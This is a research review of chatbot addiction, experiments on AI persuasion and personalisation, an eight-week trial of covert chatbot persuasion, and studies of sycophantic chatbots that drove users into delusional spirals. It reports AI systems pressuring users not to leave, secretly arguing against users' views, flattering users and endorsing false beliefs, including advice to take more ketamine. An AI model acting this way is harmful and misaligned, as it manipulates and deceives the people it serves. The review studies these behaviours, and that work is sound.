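People who already consider themselves addicted give the most detailed accounts of losing control. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* identifies three types among 334 Reddit entries. In all three, users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which is what "genie" in the title refers to.

| Type | Entries | What users describe | What draws them in |
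|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Living in invented stories, often with several characters | Escape from daily life, contact with admired characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner | Intimacy, a listener they cannot hurt, free "therapy" |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Asking question after question and neglecting other things | Instant answers on any subject |

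The type of the remaining entries was unknown. Roleplay was the most common of the three types, although much research on chatbot dependence has focused on companionship. Many of the roleplay users were already prone to maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasy so absorbing that it interferes with life, and said that chatbots had made their daydreams more vivid.

Some accounts closely resemble the clinical criteria. One user reopened the chatbot whenever they tried to return to an old hobby. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 45 (23%) reported relapse and 38 (19%) reported withdrawal. Simply cutting down or quitting helped in 13 cases and failed in 15, but for roleplay users, substitutes such as writing stories or taking up a related hobby helped in 18 of 19 cases. Making human connections helped all four companion users who rated it and none of the three roleplay users who did. These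 samples are too small to guide treatment, but people who say they are addicted to chatbots may need different kinds of help.

The researchers found these entries by searching Reddit for terms such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They kept the posts closest in meaning to their search terms, along with up to three of the top comments on each. A sample of self-described addicts contains no contented heavy users for comparison, and it cannot show how common addiction is or which type is most common among chatbot users in general. It is also impossible to tell from a Reddit post whether someone met every criterion for a year, or whether the trouble came from the chatbot or from earlier loneliness or daydreaming.

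The entries also give little reason to blame profiles. The researchers link the three types to design features including customisation, agreeable replies and instant answers, none of which requires stored information about the user. In roleplay, the user usually shapes the character. Character.AI pressured people who tried to delete their accounts with a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". The researchers suggest that a chatbot's memory may strengthen the habit by making users feel understood, but they did not test this.

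### How many people are affected

No one can reliably say how many people are addicted to chatbots, because researchers have not agreed on what to count. A review by Dagnino and colleagues divides the evidence into three categories: compulsive use, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Compulsive use was associated with depression and loneliness, while excessive reliance was associated with academic stress and trust in AI. A single rate of "AI dependence" could therefore include both a student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who depends on a companion chatbot for comfort. More than half of the review's 37 studies recruited students, and 17 came from China, so their rates might not apply to other groups.

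The answer also depends on who defines dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 (26%) agreed that they were dependent on AI, but those 74 as a group did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. They described dependence as constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing tasks over to AI, and they worried about losing skills and confidence. Few of them used chatbots to manage their feelings. The questionnaires may be missing a real problem, but it is probably not what clinicians call addiction. Milton and colleagues recruited partly through a newsletter for interns at Microsoft, so 26% is not an estimate for all young adults.

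In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from an analysis of conversations that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The same share of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be about 1.8 million people. But emotional attachment is not the same as addiction, and an analysis of conversations cannot show whether someone has tried to stop using the chatbot or lost a job because of it.

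The other available figures measure a variety of things:

| Group | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in a follow-up study, mostly of general assistants (Suh and colleagues) | 7 of 114 (6%) | An average score above the midpoint for problematic use |
| Chatbot users aged 18 to 25 (Milton and colleagues) | 74 of 290 (26%) | Calling themselves dependent |
| Adult users of Character.AI (Zhang and colleagues) | 331 of 439 (75%) | Still using chatbots about a year later |
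| American teenagers, chatbots of any kind (cited by Ibrahim and colleagues) | 12% | Turning to chatbots for personal support |
| American teenagers, companion chatbots (cited by Zhang and colleagues) | About 75% | Having ever used one |

The 6% figure has no clinical meaning, because the midpoint is not a threshold for a disorder and no one in the sample averaged even "somewhat agree". It may also be too low for people at greater risk. Participants who did not return for the follow-up were more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

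Three-quarters of American teenagers have tried a companion chatbot, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann that Zhang and colleagues cite. These figures measure use rather than disorder, and the larger one includes teenagers who tried a chatbot twice and lost interest. To find out how many have a disorder, researchers would need to interview a representative sample of teenage users and apply the ICD-11 requirements.

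It isn't clear that younger users are at greater risk. Dagnino and colleagues found that compulsive use was more common among younger people, but in the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, older adults reported more problematic use. The follow-up included only three people under 26 and no teenagers.

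## Whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive

Critics of profiling fear that it makes users easier to persuade as well as more dependent. Tailored persuasion uses information about a person to try to change their mind or behaviour. Political campaigns and advertisers already use a form of it called microtargeting, sending different messages to different people.

In some experiments on tailored persuasion, a few facts about a person apparently made an AI much more persuasive, but in others they made almost no difference. Part of this apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared. To isolate the effect of tailoring, they have to test the same persuader with and without the information. Some of the most striking figures instead come from comparing a chatbot that had the information with a human who did not, or a message that suits its reader with one written for somebody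 else.

### Debating with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people in the United States took part in 600 short online debates. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and was randomly assigned a side. In half the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to find more convincing arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

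The headline result was an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent. This figure compares GPT-4 *with* personal details to human opponents *without* them. To turn it into a probability, suppose that two persuaders are equally good and leave out ties. Each then does better half the time, so the odds are 50/50, or 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

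GPT-4 with access to personal details did better than a human in about 64% of comparisons that were not ties. This does not mean that 64% of people changed their minds. On average, opinions moved 0.36 points further towards GPT-4's position than towards a human opponent's on the five-point scale.

The same conversion works for the other comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% range | Chance of doing better, leaving out ties |
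|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details, against humans without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without details, against humans without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Humans with details, against humans without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 with details, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 60% |

Only the last row isolates what the personal details added to GPT-4, and its range includes zero effect. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. They now urge caution in crediting the result to personalisation, since GPT-4 may simply argue well. The best estimate still favours personalisation, but the experiment had too few debates to show whether it gives a useful advantage or none.

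Some later papers have overstated the result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) correctly states that the 81.2% is relative to humans without personal data, but cites it as evidence that personalisation is "a decisive factor". Supporting that conclusion requires the comparison between personalised and untailored GPT-4.

### The largest experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, enough participants to measure even a small benefit from knowing the user. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

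The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the chatbot's replies to each person. The simplest was to add the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of those conversations came with personal details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of details to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

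Across all three methods, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, out of 100 points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
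| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, and tailoring made it roughly 5% more effective. Picking the best reply added only 0.63 points with commercial models, not much more than tailoring did.

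The number of factual claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness better than tailoring did. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion, so tailoring had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

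Two smaller experiments also found no clear benefit from targeting. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's targeted political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when the model had more facts about the reader. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither microtargeting nor conversation did demonstrably better than a single generic message.

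Smaller studies can miss real effects, though. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) argue that their own result does not show that tailoring cannot work. They tested one model with one style of instruction, and said their finding might be a lower bound on what AI could do.

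Users soon give even an "untailored" chatbot some information about themselves. Someone arguing about rent control will usually say what they think of it and why, which is much of what the simplest form of tailoring supplied in advance. The experiment therefore measured the value of having that information before the conversation.

### Matching messages to personality

Tailoring did better in earlier research. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Then 120 people said which advertisement in each pair was more effective and filled in a personality questionnaire.

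People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the advertisement written for extraverts. The figures were 0.36 for openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) and 0.29 for conscientiousness, but agreeableness had no reliable effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

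In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, other researchers found a similar pattern with real political advertisements from Facebook. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when its predicted appeal to open-minded people matched their own openness. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to political advertisements tailored to personality, and the advertisements kept their persuasive advantage. This result counts against the claim by critics of profiling that tailoring works partly because people cannot see it, but it also suggests that a warning label would give people little protection.

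However, people in the iPhone experiment chose between advertisements written for opposite personalities. A shy person might choose the quiet advertisement over the one about parties, even if a plain advertisement about the camera would have worked just as well. The experiment also measured which advertisement people thought was more effective, not whether either made them want the phone.

In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), 400 people rated one-line phone advertisements that GPT-3.5 or human writers wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). Very open people rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, compared with 3.69 for other people. People high in neuroticism gave the advertisement aimed at them a lower rating than other people did, 3.77 compared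 with 4.15, but this difference could be due to chance. The study compared different people's reactions to the same advertisement, so open people's higher ratings may simply mean that they like new phones.

### Donation appeals with a true or false profile

Researchers can separate the benefit of a well-matched message from the harm of a mismatched one only if they also test a generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that used all three, with 1,300 Americans in total. Each person read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Each set of three had one generic post, one suited to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited to someone with the opposite profile. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the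 charities.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post over generic posts. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who, unlike those in the first, wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves. That may have made tailoring more effective, although its benefit did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

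The effect of a false profile was clearer in the second experiment's ratings. Readers scored GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its falsely tailored posts 4.55. Correct tailoring therefore didn't raise the score, but false tailoring lowered it, so comparing only the two tailored versions would have made tailoring look useful. Some of the advantage in the earlier personality studies could also come from false tailoring making messages less persuasive.

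### Heart rate and pupil size

A person's state of mind, unlike their age or politics, can change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use bodily signals to adapt as it talked. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the software gave the chatbot measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size were varying. The researchers did not tell participants about this until halfway through the session.

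In the first half, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). The odds of such a move were about 3.2 times as high with the signals.

This is a much larger effect than Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. The study was very small, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. When the chatbot had the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. As a result, it asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without the signals. A more assertive style might have persuaded people regardless of their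 heart rate. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions but secretly giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate.

After people learned about the signals, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points, but how far their opinions moved did not clearly change. The researchers cannot attribute the fall to disclosure, because participants were always told halfway through. One participant still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

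### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in the information they used and in what they compared tailoring with:

| Experiment | Information about the person | Compared with | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | The same model without them | Better in 60% of cases, but possibly by chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographic and political details | The same models without them | 0.43 points more movement out of 100 |
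| Matz and colleagues, first experiment | Personality | An advertisement for the opposite personality | Preferred for three of four traits |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Personality | The same advertisement, seen by other people | Higher ratings for openness only |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | A generic appeal | No extra money in one experiment, slightly more in the other |
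| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | The same model without the signals or instructions to use them | Opinions moved in 53% of conversations instead of 26% |

One possible reason for the weak results is that the models had too little useful information about people. It is hard to tell why someone opposes a particular tax just from knowing that they are a 50-year-old conservative. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues still found only a small benefit when they gave their models people's own reasons for their views.

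A model may also use good information badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, in which case its targeted messages would not have suited the people they were meant for. Salvi and colleagues used a very simple instruction and expect that better instructions, or psychological information, could produce stronger effects. But the largest experiment included models trained specifically to use personal details, and they gained less than a point in persuasiveness.

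A strong generic message also leaves less room for improvement. In both of Caffier and colleagues' experiments, tailoring made readers more likely to press "Like" on posts by human writers, but it did not significantly help GPT-4.5's posts, which were already more popular. In Meguellati and colleagues' second experiment, 59% of 800 people preferred an AI advertisement made without any information about them to a human-made one. If this explanation is right, tailoring should matter less as models improve, unless they also get much better at using information about people.

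Pooling the published studies does not yet settle whether knowing the user makes a chatbot more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the 12, from the GPT-4 debates, involved a personalised message.

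### Changing opinions and prompting action

Most of these experiments measured opinions or ratings, but advertisers and campaigns want people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive ones raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

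The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. The individual strategies give stronger evidence. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

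Even if tailoring has only a small effect on opinions, it may therefore have a larger effect on behaviour. The petition experiments did not test tailoring, and the donation experiments involved tiny sums. In the second donation experiment, correctly tailored posts raised slightly more money overall, even though readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive.

The petition results also suggest that a profile could help a persuader find people who already support a cause. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. For example, a chatbot that remembered a user's anger about factory farming could ask that user to sign an animal welfare petition and leave everyone else alone. The profile could be useful even if the chatbot used the same words with everyone it asked. The other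 experiments could not detect this advantage because they chose at random whom to persuade.

### What months of conversation could add

The profiles in these experiments mostly describe what kind of person someone is. A profile built over months could also record which arguments have persuaded them, whose judgement they trust and when they tend to give in.

Suppose a woman has told a chatbot at different times that her father lost his savings to a pushy salesman, that she always asks her sister about money and, last week, that she had been promoted. A chatbot selling pensions could avoid sounding like a salesman, suggest that she show the plan to her sister, and raise the subject now because she is no longer worried about rent, as she was in the spring. It could not learn any of this from her age, party and personality scores. Whether such a pitch would work is a separate question from whether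 it would be wrong.

Knowing the user may not make a chatbot much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their reply-picking model on more than 56,000 conversations, so it could learn which replies worked on which kinds of people, but personal details still added little. However, the model learned from other people's reactions rather than from months of talking with the same user. Chatbots also often fail to use what they remember, as Sumida and colleagues found with their diary companion. If the woman has since fallen out with her sister, an outdated note could backfire, as the falsely tailored posts did.

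The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing a profile that grows with use. By the last session, the two profile groups had partly overcome their early reluctance to take advice. Among people whose chatbots had a questionnaire portrait, willingness to take advice rose significantly faster than in the control group. But these chatbots were helping people with their relationships, not trying to persuade them of a position someone else had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a much longer trial, but that trial varied whether the chatbot secretly tried to persuade people, not how much it knew about them.

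No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has months of a person's own chatbot conversations. The companies already have these conversations, but outside researchers would have to ask volunteers to share their private chats, or to use a research chatbot for months before it tried to change their minds.

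## What weeks of conversation do to users' beliefs

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions right after one conversation on a subject the researchers chose. A chatbot that someone uses every day might influence them a little at a time, on subjects that come up naturally. Those small effects could add up over weeks, or each could fade before the next one occurs.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

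*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a trial that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot platform with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform through set tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers asked people who already used AI to provide a document in which their usual chatbot described the user's preferences, then added it to the new chatbot's instructions. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

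The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In one group of 1,422, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already touched on a topic like jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. One of them, with 632 people, also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

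| Movement towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 95% range for the effect of the hidden arguments was almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

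### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still not come across basic income.

But this explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who read at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the whole average effect came from about half the group, and the effect on those people was:

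0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The arguments were also short. Conversations that mentioned basic income contained a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people had last read a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. These people were not randomly selected, but the pattern suggests that the arguments had some effect that soon faded.

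Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers would then be more likely to react. However, an earlier test on their platform suggests that hidden persuasion can work reasonably well if people are already discussing the subject. In July, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instructions moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income.

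Political subjects seldom come up. According to Anthropic figures that the paper cites, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 featured elections or voting. But a woman who talks to a chatbot about her marriage most evenings gives it a chance to influence her each time. The trial is therefore good evidence that secretly changing people's politics is hard, but much weaker evidence about advice on relationships or money.

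Other features of the trial could have biased the result in either direction. Payment and the suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, and the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it. But they had told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them warier. They also did not train the models to persuade, and they kept the arguments brief to avoid suspicion.

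A company could be less restrained, but users noticed even this much persuasion. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they rated their chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other groups, but they were paid to. All three groups included people with imported preferences, so the trial did not test what a profile adds.

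### How long persuasion lasts

The effect in the social media test fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks. The nine-week result could easily be due to chance. PsyPost reports that in experiments on voters by Hause Lin and others, about a third of the shift in opinion remained some weeks later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. In the experiments, AI models and human persuaders, including world champion debaters, argued for positions on ten British policy issues. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 participants rated their opinions again.

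| Persuader | Effect straight after, out of 100 points | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% range of the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect had therefore shrunk by about 85%, but some of it remained months after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In a separate experiment on behaviour, people persuaded by an AI model gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something neutral. In a follow-up that they had not registered in advance, the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect a difference.

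If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the effect of the hidden arguments at the end of the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first that would have measured any fading, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

Even persuasion that fades can build up if people meet it often enough. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by an amount *e*, and a share *r* of that shift is left by the time of the next one. Over many conversations, the total approaches:

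e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

In the social media test, 58% of the effect remained after three weeks. If people had such a conversation every three weeks, and each worked as well as the first, the total effect would level off at about 2.4 times that of one conversation. More frequent conversations would raise that limit. But people may get tired of an argument or think of replies to it, in which case later conversations would add less.

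The trial of hidden arguments gives only weak evidence on whether more conversations persuade people more. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot many openings had an average of 1.87 conversations in which it tried to persuade them, compared with 0.78 for people expected to give it few. They were no more persuaded. But if the effect had been proportional to the number of these conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the trial was too small to detect reliably.

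### Four debates on the same topic

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 770 Italian adults who talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person was assigned one model and one topic for all four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

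*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people mostly kept their convictions from week to week. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and outgoing. They also scored higher on need for cognition, so enjoying mental effort did not seem to protect people and may have made them more willing to follow an argument.

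The word "only" in that title is too strong. The study had no comparison group that talked about something else. Asking people how much their opinion has changed also doesn't show which way it changed, so someone who became *more* certain might report a large change. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message and to keep to the topic, but not to argue for a particular position. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

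People may also agree with a chatbot more readily as they get used to it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which participants' rate of agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The AI's help improved their performance during the sessions, so agreeing more often may have been sensible.

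### When the chatbot takes the user's side

In all these studies, the AI challenged people's beliefs or tried to change them. A chatbot can also strengthen a belief the user already holds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, some while talking with a chatbot. Their opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's answers shifted towards theirs, and personalisation amplified the shifts. Memory could carry this agreement into later conversations, since some memory systems save a user's claim but lose the correction.

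In extreme cases, which researchers call delusional spirals, people have become certain of bizarre ideas. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office tasks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

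*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered such harm, one of whom died by suicide. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a romantic declaration or a claim that the chatbot is conscious. A Gemini model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of three human readers 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and the human readers often disagreed with one another.

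By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the next three messages.

Moore and colleagues also tested how long conversations continued after different kinds of messages, allowing for how far into the conversation each message came. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be conscious.

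This does not show that romance kept people talking. A manic episode, for example, could lead someone both to chat all night and to declare their love for the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that these messages could either promote heavy use or result from it.

Like the Reddit posts by self-described addicts, the logs come only from people in trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are or to tell whether chatbots are just as flattering to heavy users who stay well. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, but that number depends on who had heard of the group and was willing to come forward.

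Some participants worked hard to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One asked for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new chats and kept revising it. The message was not a user profile, since it described the chatbot, but the participant's effort shows how much continuity can matter to someone who feels attached. Moore and colleagues did not compare people whose chatbots had a memory feature with people whose chatbots did not.

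### How agreement can produce certainty

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could produce a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. Their imaginary user starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In each round she says they are one or the other, and the more she believes they are dangerous, the more often she says so. The chatbot then gives her one piece of evidence.

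In the model, vaccines are safe, but the evidence is mixed. Each piece points to the truth with a probability of 3/5 and to the falsehood with a probability of 2/5. The user knows this and assumes that the chatbot picks evidence at random. A report of danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5), so each one multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5:

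new odds = old odds × 1.5

Her odds start at 1, a probability of 50%. She says she is worried, and a sycophantic chatbot reports some danger. Her odds rise to 1.5, or 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the worry again. A second such reply raises the odds to 2.25, or 69%. After 12 such replies in a row, the odds are about 130, and she is more than 99% sure of something false.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Half the simulated users became 99% certain of a false claim when the chatbot always flattered them and could invent evidence, compared with almost none when it was impartial. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply in ten still misled significantly more users than the impartial one.

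Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose it sees two true pieces of evidence in each round. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports danger 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one can report danger to a worried user whenever at least one of the two pieces suggests it, and the chance of that is:

1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 0.64

The user therefore hears more evidence of danger than of safety, even though every statement is true. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but some still spiralled, particularly when the flattery was too rare to be obvious.

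The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral, but it doesn't establish that sycophancy caused Torres's. The user in the model hears nothing from friends, doctors or newspapers, which might stop the spiral. The chatbot in the model also needs no profile, because it responds only to the opinion the user has just expressed. This fits the view that training matters most, although a profile could let a chatbot agree with an opinion before the user repeats it.

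In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loop in the chat logs of 19 people, many of them from the same support group. They estimated how much each message that endorsed a delusion raised the chance of another, and how quickly that influence faded. They expressed the fading as a half-life, the number of further messages the influenced side sends before the influence halves.

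| Influence | Half-life, in messages |
|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier messages roughly tripled, on average, the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot that has once endorsed a false idea may therefore keep returning to it after the user has moved on, and each time could draw the user back.

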